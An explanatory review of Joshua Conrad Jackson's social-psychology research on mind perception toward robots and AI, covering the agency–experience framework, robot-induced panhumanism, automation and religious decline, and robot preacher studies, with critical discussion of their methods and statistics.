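# Joshua Conrad Jackson on how people attribute minds to robots and AI

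## Agency and experience: the framework Jackson built on (2007 to 2019)

Joshua Conrad Jackson is a social psychologist at Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, where he is an assistant professor in behavioral science. He mainly studies cultural evolution, or how beliefs, values and customs change as societies change. According to Chicago Booth, he focuses on how emotion, moral psychology and religion shift when societies grow larger, more diverse and more connected. He studied psychology and East Asian history at McGill University, earned a doctorate in social psychology at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and held a postdoctoral fellowship at Northwestern University before joining Chicago Booth in 2023. According to the University of Chicago's *Joshua Conrad Jackson* profile, his methods include experiments, computer analysis of language, statistics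 on ethnographic records and simulations of interacting individuals.

One strand of this work studies reactions to robots and AI, and much of that strand concerns mind perception, the judgement that something can think or feel, whether or not it can. A person who calls a dog ashamed or a chatbot bored is perceiving a mind, and a psychologist can measure that judgement without knowing what goes on in the dog or the chatbot. Jackson uses a framework developed at Harvard in the 2000s by the psychologist Kurt Gray, who later worked at Chapel Hill, and Gray's colleagues. The publication list of Gray's research group, the Deepest Beliefs Lab, includes more than a dozen articles that Jackson and Gray wrote together between 2017 and 2023.

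### The 2007 survey

Psychologists had generally assumed that mind is a single quantity that things have more or less of. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner tested that assumption. They chose 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old infant, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a sociable robot that responds to people's social signals with gaze, facial expressions and babbling.

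Each visitor to the survey website chose one question, which concerned either one of 18 mental capacities, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain, or one of six personal judgements, such as which character the visitor liked more. The visitor then compared all 78 possible pairs of the 13 characters, marking on a five-point scale whether one character ranked higher or both were equal. Gray and colleagues collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, whom they recruited through links on psychology websites. The respondents were 64% female, 78% white and 70% Christian, with an average age of 30, so they do not represent people in general.

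Gray and colleagues averaged the answers to give each of the 13 characters one score on each of the 18 capacities. They then correlated the capacities across characters. Hunger and fear, for example, would count as close if the characters that ranked high on one also ranked high on the other. Finally, they ran a principal components analysis, which replaces many correlated measures with a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions passed the usual cut-off of explaining more variance than a single capacity does by itself, and together they explained 97% of the variance.

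One dimension, experience, covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The other, agency, covers self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Hunger is the clearest marker of experience, with a loading (in effect, a correlation with the dimension) of .97 on experience and .15 on agency. Self-control shows nearly the reverse pattern, at .18 and .97. Consciousness loads almost equally on the two dimensions (.71 on experience and .69 on agency), as does thought (.68 and .73).

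The paper reports that experience accounts for 88% of the variance and agency for 8%, but these shares describe the solution before rotation, the step in which the analyst turns the two axes until each capacity lies as close as possible to one of them. After rotation, each dimension accounts for about 48%, calculated from the published loadings, so the original figures don't mean that agency hardly mattered. The 88% does show that most capacities rose and fell together across these 13 characters, which matters for the later dispute over how many dimensions there are.

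Respondents put themselves and other healthy adults at the top of both dimensions and the dead woman at the bottom of both. Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) reported that they saw the infant as full of feeling but unaccountable for its actions, and God as an agent with little capacity to feel. The fetus and the man in a vegetative state were rated low on agency and midway on experience. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), a later study with ratings of 26 entities, places Kismet's 2007 agency score between the chimpanzee's and the five-year-old's, and its experience score about level with a dead person's.

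These positions varied somewhat with respondents' beliefs. Gray and colleagues ran 234 comparisons between groups of respondents and found 23 significant differences, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Respondents who were more religious saw more agency in God and less in the chimpanzee, the dog, the girl and the woman. Republicans saw less agency in the robot than Democrats did.

### Blame and protection

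The personal judgements made the framework useful to moral psychology. Respondents judged which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the 13 characters, these judgements correlated .82 with agency and only .22 with experience. Respondents also judged which character it would be more painful to harm, and those judgements correlated .85 with experience and .26 with agency. The authors connected this to Aristotle's distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong and be held responsible for it, and moral patients, who can have right or wrong done to them. Moral patients have moral standing, which means their interests count.

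Kurt Gray, then a doctoral student, gave the Harvard Gazette one example involving experience and one involving agency. If people think a man in a vegetative state still has feelings, withdrawing his life support seems wrong to them. A court hearing an insanity defence is weighing the defendant's agency.

Each of these correlations rests on 13 data points. The harm question also measures how bad the respondent would feel, which is not quite the same as believing that the victim has a right to be left alone. Four of the six judgements, including liking a character and wanting to save it from destruction, correlated with both dimensions, with coefficients from .38 to .72. A survey of this kind measures perceived moral standing and cannot establish what a robot is actually owed, which is a question for ethics.

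The adult woman, the family dog and the robot Kismet illustrate the scheme. Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013), in *Robots with Display Screens*, note that the 2007 respondents rated the robot below a human adult on both dimensions but above the dog in agency. *Robots As Intentional Agents*, a review of research on social robots, groups puppies with babies as beings that feel a great deal but can do little. The comparison extends to two hypothetical cases. In the first, each of the three has caused a death. In the second, someone must harm one of them.

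| | Agency | Experience | Blame for the death | Reluctance to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult woman | High | High | Most | High |
| Family dog | Low | High | Least | High |
| Kismet | Middling | Almost none | Some | Least |

The last two columns are predictions from the correlations, not scores that Gray and colleagues report. They imply that people would blame the robot more than the dog but hardly mind breaking it, even though punishing something that cannot suffer would be strange.

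### A machine that seems to feel

If people expect machines to act but not to feel, then a machine that appears to feel should bother them. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, used this idea to explain the uncanny valley. The roboticist Masahiro Mori had suggested in 1970 that robots become more likeable as they become more humanlike, until they come too close to human and become unnerving. Gray and Wegner proposed that a humanlike face unsettles people because it leads them to attribute experience to the robot.

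In their first experiment, 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its lifelike face, and others saw it from behind, with the wiring exposed. On a scale from 1 to 5, unease averaged 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring. The face also raised perceived experience from 1.30 to 1.71 but barely changed perceived agency. A mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable affects another through a third, was consistent with the proposal that the face caused unease partly by increasing perceived experience. The effect is small, though, and 1.77 is still close to "not at all". Broadbent and colleagues add that the front and back views differ in more than how human they look.

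In the next experiment, Gray and Wegner showed no face and had 45 people read about a supercomputer. One version was only powerful, another could plan and control itself, and another could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. Unease averaged 1.22 for the powerful machine, 1.36 for the planner and 3.27 for the one with feelings. The difference is very large, although each group had only about 15 people. The last experiment tested the reverse, a person without feelings, by showing 44 people a photograph of a man. Unease averaged 2.88 when he was described as unable to feel, 1.98 when he was described as unable to plan and 1.88 when he was described as normal.

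Gray and Wegner concluded that people see experience as fundamental to humans and fundamentally missing from machines. A sceptic might object that people were just reacting to the strangeness of reading about a hungry supercomputer. Gray and Wegner conceded that they had used a narrow set of stimuli, and that monkeys also show an uncanny valley, which suggests that perceived mind cannot be the whole cause.

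Later evidence is mixed. *Mind reading machines*, a study of reactions to emotion-reading technology, sums up several experiments in which people found machines with experience harder to accept, and often eerier, than machines with agency. But when Broadbent and colleagues had a healthcare robot take the blood pressure of 30 people, the participants saw the most mind in the version with a humanlike face on its screen and liked it best. They found a silver-faced version eeriest, though they saw only a moderate amount of mind in it. So the 2012 result looks better supported for machines that people are told can feel than for machines that just have a face.

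### One dimension, two, three or five

All of this assumes that agency and experience are the right dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, thought that the 2007 survey could not show this. Each respondent compared characters on a single capacity, so the results show how characters differ from one another but not which capacities people think belong together.

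Weisman and colleagues reversed the procedure. They asked 405 people to judge either a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities, repeated the study with 406 more, and later extended it to 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human. Three groups of capacities appeared each time. The "body" group included hunger, pain and tiredness, along with free will. "Heart" included pride and guilt, but also self-restraint and telling right from wrong. "Mind" included memory, sight, hearing and working toward a goal. Agency was therefore split across all three groups. This could matter for AI because people readily granted robots sight and a sense of temperature, which are kinds of experience, but withheld free will and moral judgement, which are kinds of agency.

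To test whether their longer list of capacities explained the disagreement, Weisman and colleagues used the 2007 procedure with all 40 capacities and 549 people. They found something close to agency and experience, so the disagreement comes mainly from what each participant has to compare.

In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) also found three dimensions, but divided them differently: affect, moral and mental regulation, and "reality interaction", which covers perceiving, learning, communicating and acting. When he asked 159 people which capacities they would want a home or military robot to have, he found five. Affect split into negative feelings and positive social ones, and moral thinking separated from understanding other people. The evidence for five dimensions is weaker than the evidence for three, because Malle's preferred statistical test indicated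 three here as well. He set that solution aside because he could not interpret it.

Some evidence also suggests that people perceive minds along a single dimension. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites findings of one dimension alongside those of two and three, and the 88% in the 2007 data also points toward one. A Japanese retest does too, on a close look. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, surveyed 500 people about seven targets and reported the same two dimensions, agency and experience. Yet all 18 capacities load at .62 or more on the experience dimension, and thought loads higher on it than hunger does, so it resembles a general scale of mind. Robots and supercomputers also scored above adult humans in agency, which Takahashi and colleagues attributed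 to Japanese attitudes toward objects. Part of the reason may be that hunger and pain count against a target on their agency dimension, which raises the scores of machines because they are seen as lacking both.

Counting components again will not settle the matter, because the number found depends on the method. A better test would have the same people rate many entities on many capacities and then see which scores predict blame and protection. For example, two robots might have equal agency scores, but one is good at remembering and planning while the other is good at self-restraint and telling right from wrong. If people blame them equally for the same harm, a single agency dimension is enough, but if they blame the self-restrained robot much more, the finer divisions are useful. If agency and experience predict blame and protection equally well, there is little reason to separate them.

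*Perceived AGI* (2026) calls the number of dimensions unsettled. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) points out that one person may see a mind in an AI in one setting and deny it in another, a complication that settling the number would not remove. The dispute over the number also affects Jackson's data, because ratings of agency and experience merged in his 2023 experiments on robot preachers.

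Before the robot studies, Jackson and Gray examined how people picture God, in *The Faces of God in America* (2018), written with Hester, and *When a Good God Makes Bad People* (2019). The Deepest Beliefs Lab lists these papers under religion, morality and new methods, not mind perception, which suggests that they were studies of religious belief rather than attempts to measure how much agency and experience people attribute to God.

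## Robots as a group unlike humans (2020 to 2023)

Jackson's 2020 work on robots was about how people see one another. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) suggested that automation, which many writers expected to set groups of workers against each other, could also bring them together.

Jackson and colleagues based their reasoning on the common ingroup identity model, a theory of how prejudice can fall. People treat members of their own group better than outsiders, but they belong to many groups at once, from a family up to the human species. When they think in terms of a larger group, they can come to see someone of another race as a fellow member. Jackson and colleagues proposed that robots lead people to think of all humans as one group because robots are outside it. Christians and Muslims hold different beliefs, and Latinos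 and Asians may eat different foods, but they are all flesh and blood and they all eat. The researchers used the term "panhumanism" for the resulting sense of closeness to all humans, whatever their race, religion or country.

Realistic group conflict theory leads to the rival prediction. According to this theory, groups become hostile when they compete for scarce resources, so if robots leave fewer jobs, workers should resent immigrants and minorities more. As a precedent, Jackson and colleagues cite the outsourcing of American jobs to India and China, which led to anti-Asian prejudice in the United States.

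### Six studies of prejudice

The article gives a total sample of 3,312, though the final samples listed for the six studies add up to 3,022. In Study 1, 181 people recruited online rated how anxious robots and four human outgroups made them: people of a different race, religion or sexual orientation, and immigrants. They also said which of these groups they would refuse to live near, and answered questions about whether immigrants try hard enough or push too fast for recognition. Anxiety about robots correlated at -.18 with anxiety about the outgroups, -.16 with refusing them as neighbours and -.25 with scores on the immigrant questions. So people who worried more about robots were slightly less prejudiced. The correlations are weak, and they can't show that thinking about robots changes how people view these groups.

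In Study 2, an experiment, some participants read an article called "Robots: Here to Stay?", about robots taking human jobs, and others read "Robots: Just a Fad?", which described automation as largely a myth. Among the 323 people who passed the attention checks, those who read the first article reported less prejudice on all three measures, but the differences were small (d = 0.19 to 0.22, about a fifth of a standard deviation). The p values were .044, .048 and .09, and none would be significant after a standard correction for running three tests. The experiment had no neutral group, so the second article might have raised prejudice instead of the first one lowering it.

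Study 3 produced stronger results. Jackson and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and asked 599 people to rate the four outgroups, from 1 to 100, as a child's spouse, a manager, a politician, a surgeon and a military commander. Half of the participants also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for each role, and they rated the human outgroups 7.71 points higher on average than the other half did (p < .001). Panhumanism is one explanation, but the result could also be a contrast effect. People who are also rating a robot may give any human a higher score without feeling closer to humanity.

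The wage game in Study 4 measured decisions about money instead of attitudes. Each of 729 participants imagined being the treasurer of a futuristic community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among 30 members, giving each between $0 and $200. They saw each member's photograph and job title. In the control condition, the members were ten White, ten Black and ten Asian people. In the other condition, about a quarter of the members were robots, and participants were told that the robots lived and worked beside humans with roughly equal status.

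| Shortfall compared with White members | Humans only | Humans and robots | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black members, all participants | $4.67 | $1.29 | $3.37 (p = .02) |
| Asian members, all participants | $2.58 | $1.18 | $1.40 (p = .32) |
| Black and Asian members, White participants only | $4.37 | $1.50 | $2.87 (p = .04) |

An equal split would have given everyone $100, so the largest gap was under 5% of the average bonus. The reduction for Asian members could easily be chance. Jackson and colleagues added the analysis in the last row after collecting the data, when they realised that 185 of their participants were not White. The game does show the predicted pattern for Black members, and people may not have noticed that it was measuring prejudice, but the money was imaginary.

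### Panhumanism as the explanation

The last two studies tested whether panhumanism accounts for the effect. The 583 people in Study 5 each wrote a few sentences about the growing robot workforce, a time they had felt very anxious, or their breakfast. They then sorted 12 groups, including immigrants, Muslims and right-wing extremists, into two boxes, one of which also held "you". Their panhumanism score was the number of groups they put in the box with "you". Writing about robots raised the score by about one group, and people with higher scores were less prejudiced.

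Yet writing about robots did not reduce prejudice, with overall effects close to zero on all three measures (p = .65 to .75). Jackson and colleagues suggested that the sorting task had absorbed people's attention and weakened the prime, or that the result was sampling error. They still reported significant indirect effects through panhumanism, which rose when people wrote about robots and was associated with lower prejudice. The link between panhumanism and prejudice is only a correlation, though, and sorting immigrants into one's own box is already close to a measure of prejudice.

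Study 6 used a cleaner measure, in which people chose between pairs of circles, labelled "You" and "Humanity", with varying overlap. The 607 participants included large groups of Black and Hispanic Americans. Thinking about robots increased the overlap people chose and raised their ratings of outgroups by 5.19 points out of 100 (p = .003), with no significant differences between White, Black and Hispanic participants. The authors concluded that panhumanism fully mediated the effect, but by their published coefficients it accounts for only about 2 of the 5 points. The prompt was also leading, because it told participants that robots might soon marry people and run for office, and then asked them to consider how they might feel about other humans. The study therefore tests whether comparing humans with robots reduces prejudice when someone suggests the comparison, but not whether people would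 make it themselves.

Jackson and colleagues combined their studies and estimated an average effect of d = 0.26. This is a reasonable summary of the effect just after a brief prime, but they did not test whether it lasts. No direct replication seems to have been published.

Enakshi Dua, a sociologist at York University, raised two other objections in VICE's *Having Robot Co-Workers Will Make Us Less Racist, Researchers Think*. She worried that online surveys leave out people without access to technology, and argued that racism involves implicit biases which the study did not address. The first objection limits how far the results generalise, but does not explain why randomly assigned groups differed. The second is more serious, because most of the measures were direct questions about what people thought of outgroups. Castelo himself told VICE that robots "certainly aren't going to get rid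 of racism altogether".

### When automation raises prejudice

Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz provide some of the strongest evidence for the rival prediction in 12 studies, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* Seven of the studies used American and European survey data from 1986 to 2017 and found that people who thought automation was more harmful to workers also had more negative attitudes toward immigrants, even after adjusting for political ideology and other worries about employment. This result is nearly the reverse of Jackson's Study 1 and draws on much broader data. In a final experiment, participants deciding whom a company should lay off chose a larger percentage of immigrants when the company was automating than when it was restructuring.

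Jackson and colleagues had found a similar pattern. Across 37 nations, those that automated fastest over 42 years also had larger increases in prejudice, partly because unemployment rose. To reconcile this with their experiments, they suggested that robots reduce prejudice when people think of them as a distinct group, like humanoid robots in a factory, and raise it when people see only an economic change, like self-checkout machines. They also proposed, in a commentary republished by the University of Alberta, that people might react differently if they knew about the robots, since politicians often blame immigrants for unemployment that automation caused.

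The layoff experiment counts against the second idea, at least as a full explanation. Its participants knew that technology was replacing workers and still laid off more immigrants. The experiment fits the first idea better, because the scenario described new technology rather than a group of robots. Neither research team compared the two descriptions within one experiment, which would be the obvious way to test these ideas.

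Later work gives more reason for caution, because it suggests that a shared threat doesn't reliably bring people together. In *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found across eight studies that people who felt threatened by robots were less inclined to help others, apparently because the threat raised collective anxiety. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity* describes research in which exposure to highly capable robots reduced people's sense of personal mastery and so increased their desire for clear social rankings. Neither result is about prejudice as such.

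People don't always treat robots as outsiders. In *Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020), 81 people competed in teams of humans and robots, and favoured robots on their own team over humans on the other. In the four experiments in *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* (2021), people felt more empathy for teammates than for opponents, and this bias was as strong for robots as for humans. The common ingroup identity model can accommodate these findings, since under it, who counts as "us" depends on which group people have in mind. But the findings make it harder to predict what will happen in a workplace where the robot is a colleague and the rival is another company.

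### What the argument assumes about minds

The argument depends on people seeing robots as fundamentally unlike humans. Gray's earlier work suggests they might do so partly because they expect machines to lack experience. Yet none of the six studies in the 2020 article reports a measure of perceived mind, such as ratings of whether robots can think, plan, suffer or enjoy anything.

The effect may not depend on whether people attribute minds to robots, because humans also differ from robots physically, in having flesh and blood and needing to eat. In their commentary, the authors compared robots to the alien invaders in the film *Independence Day*, who have minds and unite humanity by attacking it. Researchers could test whether perceived mind matters by describing the same robot as either able or unable to feel and then measuring panhumanism. If people felt equally close to humanity in both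 cases, robots would be affecting them simply as another group.

There is some reason to expect a difference. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) reported experiments in which people saw machines with strong emotional intelligence as more humanlike, and then saw other people as less human. This is nearly the opposite of the 2020 effect, and it suggests that robots might make people feel closer to one another only while the robots seem cold. But Castelo's later work suggests that the boundary between humans and robots is hard to remove. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) found that people deny capabilities even to perfectly humanlike robots. So people may sometimes deny that a robot has a mind because they already see it as an outsider, rather than see it as an outsider because it seems to lack a mind.

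### Jobs, culture and religion

Jackson's next papers with Kai Chi Yam, a management researcher at the National University of Singapore, looked at other consequences of living with robots. *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors* (2022), by Yam, Tang and colleagues, found that people in American metropolitan areas with more robots searched more for job-recruiting sites, although robot density had no clear link to unemployment. In Singapore, 343 working parents felt less secure about their jobs after reading about robots in business than after reading about robots in general or work culture. In India, 118 engineers felt less secure on days when they used robots more, and this insecurity predicted burnout and rudeness to colleagues. In a final experiment, writing about a personal value reduced the insecurity. These results support the rival account of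 prejudice, because they suggest that people can feel their jobs are at risk even where robots have not raised unemployment. Yam and colleagues argued that robots are threatening partly because they seem to have agency without emotion, but the team took this idea from Gray's earlier work and did not measure it.

Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) argued in *Cultural Differences in People’s Reactions and Applications of Robots* that Shinto and Buddhist traditions make it natural to see spirits or souls in objects, while Western thought, shaped by Christianity, reserves minds and rights for humans. Robots would then seem like part of the natural world in Japan and like outsiders in the West. If so, the contrast that produces panhumanism should be weaker in Japan, but none of the six 2020 studies compared cultures. The evidence for the cultural difference is also mixed. Some studies found warmer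 attitudes to robots in East Asia, others found the reverse, and one found that both Japanese and American participants preferred humans. Yam, Tan and colleagues acknowledged that most of their proposed mechanisms were untested. Also, people who believe that a mountain or a robot has a spirit may not believe that it can plan or feel pain.

Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, proposed that people rely less on gods for practical help, such as curing illness or predicting the weather, when machines seem able to provide it. Across 68 countries from 2006 to 2019, religiosity fell by about 3% per decade where robots were common and barely changed where they were rare. The pattern was similar across American metropolitan areas, among New Zealanders whose jobs involved programming (a rough proxy for exposure to AI), and in an Indonesian factory.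 Chicago Booth's *Where AI Thrives, Religion May Struggle* reports Jackson's view that earlier research does not support a strong effect of science in general, so the researchers looked for something special about AI. In an experiment with 1,371 people, those who read about AI advances reported less religious conviction than those who read about scientific ones, and they associated AI less with laws of nature. The researchers took this to suggest that AI, like God, seems to operate outside those laws. But one of the scientific texts explained photosynthesis, a natural process that might make a believer feel closer to God, and the experiment had no neutral text to rule this out. Their explanation concerns what AI can do for people, and they did not measure whether people thought it had a mind. They expected religion might last longer as a source of moral guidance, because people generally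 dislike leaving moral decisions to machines.

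## Robot preachers and the mind they seem to lack (2023)

If people still want moral guidance from religion once machines provide the practical help, a robot preacher is a good test case. In 2017 a church in Wittenberg installed BlessU-2, a robot that reads blessings in five languages. In 2019 Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, introduced Mindar, an android modelled on the deity of mercy. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), by Jackson, Yam and colleagues, reports three studies of how worshippers respond to such preachers.

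Their argument comes from research on cultural evolution. People learn most of their beliefs from others, but anyone can claim to believe something, so learners look for credibility-enhancing displays, which are acts that would harm or burden someone who did not hold the belief they profess. A person who says that blue mushrooms are safe is more convincing after eating one. People are also more likely to install solar panels when those who recommend them have their own, an example given in *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy*. In religion, celibacy, dietary restrictions and frequent prayer can have the same effect.

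Jackson and colleagues argued that a robot can recite a sermon but cannot make these displays. It cannot sincerely believe in a god if it has no capacity for belief, and celibacy is no sacrifice if it cannot feel deprived. Credibility would therefore require both agency and experience. If people think robots have little of either, they should find a robot preacher less credible and feel less committed to their religion after listening to it.

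Earlier studies had found that people who grew up around credible religious role models were more likely to be religious as adults. But devout households also put more pressure on children to believe, so these studies could not isolate the effect of credibility. With robot preachers, researchers could change the preacher without changing the congregation.

### Two temples

Study 1 took place at Kodaiji, where Mindar and a human preacher gave sermons in neighbouring buildings. Over six weeks, research assistants surveyed 422 people as they left one of the buildings. The researchers excluded 24 who had come specifically to see Mindar, which left 398. Everyone rated both preachers from 1 to 5 on statements such as that the preacher was a good religious role model and believed the sermon's message. Mindar averaged 3.12 for credibility and the human preacher 3.51.

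Each visitor received 1,000 yen (about $8) for taking part and could give any of it to the temple. Of those who had seen Mindar, 68% gave something, compared with 80% of those who had seen the human. The two groups were about equally likely to give the full amount.

Visitors had chosen which sermon to attend, and only 39% of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62% of the human preacher's. The sermons also differed, since Mindar always delivered the same 25-minute Heart Sutra sermon with audiovisual effects. The gap in donations remained after Jackson and colleagues adjusted for religious beliefs and earlier donations (p = .03), but differences they did not measure could still have contributed to it.

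The figures for earlier donations are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports that 26% of Mindar's audience and 44% of the other audience had already donated that day, but that 64% of the whole sample had. The numbers would fit if 26% and 44% were the shares who had not donated. The adjustment for earlier donations works equally well either way.

Seeing Mindar strongly affected donations among visitors who found human preachers highly credible, but had almost no effect among those who did not. The authors took this as support for their theory. However, visitors' ratings of Mindar's own credibility did not change the effect, which fits poorly with an argument about what robots lack.

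Study 2 was a preregistered experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore. A human priest recited two chapters of the Tao Te Ching on some days, and a humanoid robot, which Cosmos identifies as Pepper, recited them on others. The 239 visitors rated Pepper 1.15 points lower than the priest on the five-point credibility scale. On Pepper's days, they also rated the temple 0.80 points lower, gave back about 27% less of their payment of five Singapore dollars, going by the published coefficient, and were slightly less willing to pass on the sermon's message (p = .049). On those days, 18% agreed to distribute flyers for the temple, compared with 30% on the priest's days.

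This design was much stronger, but the researchers randomly assigned days to a preacher and then analysed the visitors as if they had assigned each one separately. People who visit on the same day share the same staff, weather and crowd, so they may respond alike. The study lasted two weeks, so it covered at most 14 days, with about 17 participants each. If responses from visitors on the same day had a correlation of only .05, the correct standard errors would be about a third larger than the published ones. The donation result would still be statistically significant after that correction, but the results for flyers and for passing on the message would not. The researchers do report that the two sets of days had no obvious differences, such as weekends against weekdays.

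Visitors who found the temple less credible tended to donate less, but donations were not associated with the preacher's credibility. According to the online supplement to *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, visitors who generally saw more mind in robots rated Pepper 0.84 points below the priest, while those who saw less mind rated it 1.48 points below. This supports the paper's explanation of the preacher's credibility. But seeing more mind in robots did not significantly reduce the damage to the temple's credibility, except on a single question about whether robots can think (p = .04). Visitors may have judged the temple for using a robot, which could suggest that it does not take its own message seriously, whatever they believe about the robot's mind.

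### One sermon, two authors

Only Study 3 measured how much mind people saw in the preacher. Jackson and colleagues analysed answers from 274 American Christians recruited online. Everyone read the same short sermon about God's power, which Jackson had written so that nobody could look up its source. Half read that a preacher had written it, and the others read that an AI program had generated it.

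Participants then imagined hearing the sermon at their own place of worship and rated how committed they would feel, for instance whether they would consider donating to their church or telling people about Christianity. They also rated the author's credibility, likability and mind. Two statements measured mind, one about whether the author was capable of "thinking and planning" (agency) and the other about "hunger and thirst" (experience, which the paper calls patiency). All ratings ran from 1 to 10.

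| Average rating | AI author | Human author | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | 3.28 | 8.57 | -5.29 |
| Credibility | 4.40 | 7.55 | -3.15 |
| Likability | 4.13 | 7.65 | -3.52 |
| Religious commitment | 5.41 | 6.41 | -1.01 |

People's ratings of the two authors' minds differed by more than two standard deviations, but this had only a modest effect on how committed they expected to feel, which differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers acknowledged that imagined commitment may not match what people would feel or do at a real service, and pointed out that the temple studies had measured behaviour.

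The order of the questions may also have mattered. Commitment was 1.46 points lower for the AI sermon when participants rated commitment first, but only 0.44 points lower when they rated credibility first. The researchers argued that this helps rule out the possibility that the credibility questions had hinted at the expected answer. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance (p = .10), but an effect of 0.44 would probably not be significant on its own.

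### From mind to commitment

To see whether perceived mind could explain the drop in commitment, Jackson and colleagues fitted a path model, a set of linked regressions that divides a total effect into routes. Each path is a standardised coefficient. For example, the path of .79 from mind to credibility means that, among people who had read about the same kind of author, those who rated the author's mind one standard deviation higher rated its credibility .79 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the paths along a route gives that route's contribution to the total effect.

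In the main path, crediting the sermon to an AI lowered perceived mind (-.75), higher perceived mind predicted higher credibility (.79), and higher credibility predicted more commitment (.58). The product of these three coefficients is about -.34. Perceived mind also predicted likability, which predicted commitment more weakly than credibility did.

| Route from AI authorship to commitment | Calculation | Contribution |
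|---|---|---|
| Through mind, then credibility | -.75 × .79 × .58 | -.34 |
| Through mind, then likability | -.75 × .81 × .34 | -.21 |
| Through mind alone | -.75 × -.10 | +.08 |
| Through credibility or likability, but not mind | (.05 × .58) + (.04 × .34) | +.04 |
| Direct | .24 | +.24 |
| Total | | -.19 |

The total effect is much smaller than the effect through the main route because positive contributions cancel more than half of the negative ones. The largest positive contribution is the direct effect. If two people saw equal mind, credibility and likability in the author, the one who thought it was an AI would report 1.20 points more commitment on the 10-point scale. By comparison, commitment falls by 1.72 points through credibility and 1.04 through likability.

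The researchers suggested that an AI sermon might benefit from its novelty, but they did not measure novelty. The positive effect could also be a by-product of the model. They randomly assigned the author's identity, but not how credible each participant found the author. Devout or agreeable people might rate both the author and their own commitment highly, which would inflate the .58 path and therefore the two negative routes. Since all the routes must add up to the -.19 found in the experiment, the direct effect would have to be positive to compensate.

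The result also depends on how the model is structured. The authors preregistered a path model with credibility, mind, likability and charisma, but did not specify how these would be connected. They disclosed this and reported a second version that treated likability as a control variable instead of a separate route. In that version, the loss through mind and credibility was still significant, but it shrank from 1.72 points to 0.86.

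### How far perceived mind explains the result

The link from perceived mind to credibility is partly built into the questions. One of the three credibility statements was that the author "believes the message of the sermon". Believing requires a mind, so people who think an AI has no mind can hardly agree with that statement. It would have been cleaner to ask only whether the author was a good source of religious guidance.

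Participants may have formed one overall impression of the author and applied it to every question. The ratings of credibility, likability, charisma, agency and patiency all correlated with one another at .72 or more. These correlations would also appear if people disliked the idea of an AI writing sermons and rated it low on everything.

Agency and patiency were especially closely correlated (.87), so the researchers averaged them into one score. Part of that correlation arises because participants rated humans high on both and the AI low on both, but a rough calculation from the published figures still gives a correlation of about .7 among people who read about the same kind of author. In the supplement, the two predict credibility almost equally well (.58 points for each point of agency and .54 for each point of patiency). Because the study measured each with only one question, it cannot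 show whether a preacher needs to think, to feel or both. Jackson and colleagues recommended testing this in cases where agency and patiency differ.

Ladak and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people generally see less experience than agency in AI. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, people who saw more agency in an AI companion expected more personal growth from it, while those who saw more experience expected a greater sense of togetherness. A congregation might likewise want wisdom from one preacher and sympathy from another.

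The researchers' best reply to doubts about the role of mind comes from participants who tend to see AI as humanlike. These people saw a smaller difference between the AI and human authors in mind, credibility and expected commitment. Once the researchers controlled for perceived mind, how humanlike people found AI was no longer significantly related to the gaps in credibility or commitment. Their account predicts this result, but it is not independent evidence, because the humanlikeness scale included a question about whether AI is conscious, which is close to asking whether it has a mind.

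Even the participants who humanised robots and AI most found them significantly less credible than human preachers. Jackson and colleagues suspected that a robot could not be fully credible as long as people saw less mind in it than in a human, and warned that making it more humanlike might only make it eerie.

They also wrote that their work provides causal evidence about credibility, whereas earlier studies had only correlations. That claim is too strong, because the experiments show that replacing a human preacher with a machine lowers commitment, but a machine differs from a human in many ways besides credibility. None of the studies varied costly displays, either. Participants in Study 3 knew nothing about the human author's sacrifices and could only assume that a preacher had made some.

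An experiment could change perceived mind directly. De Freitas and colleagues showed people a video arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Average belief in robot minds was 6.36 out of 10 after the first video and 3.02 after the second, and people who believed more expected to feel more comfortable in shops and restaurants staffed by robots. If the same videos changed how people responded to a robot's sermon, the case that perceived mind affects those responses would be much stronger.

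### Jobs that need credibility

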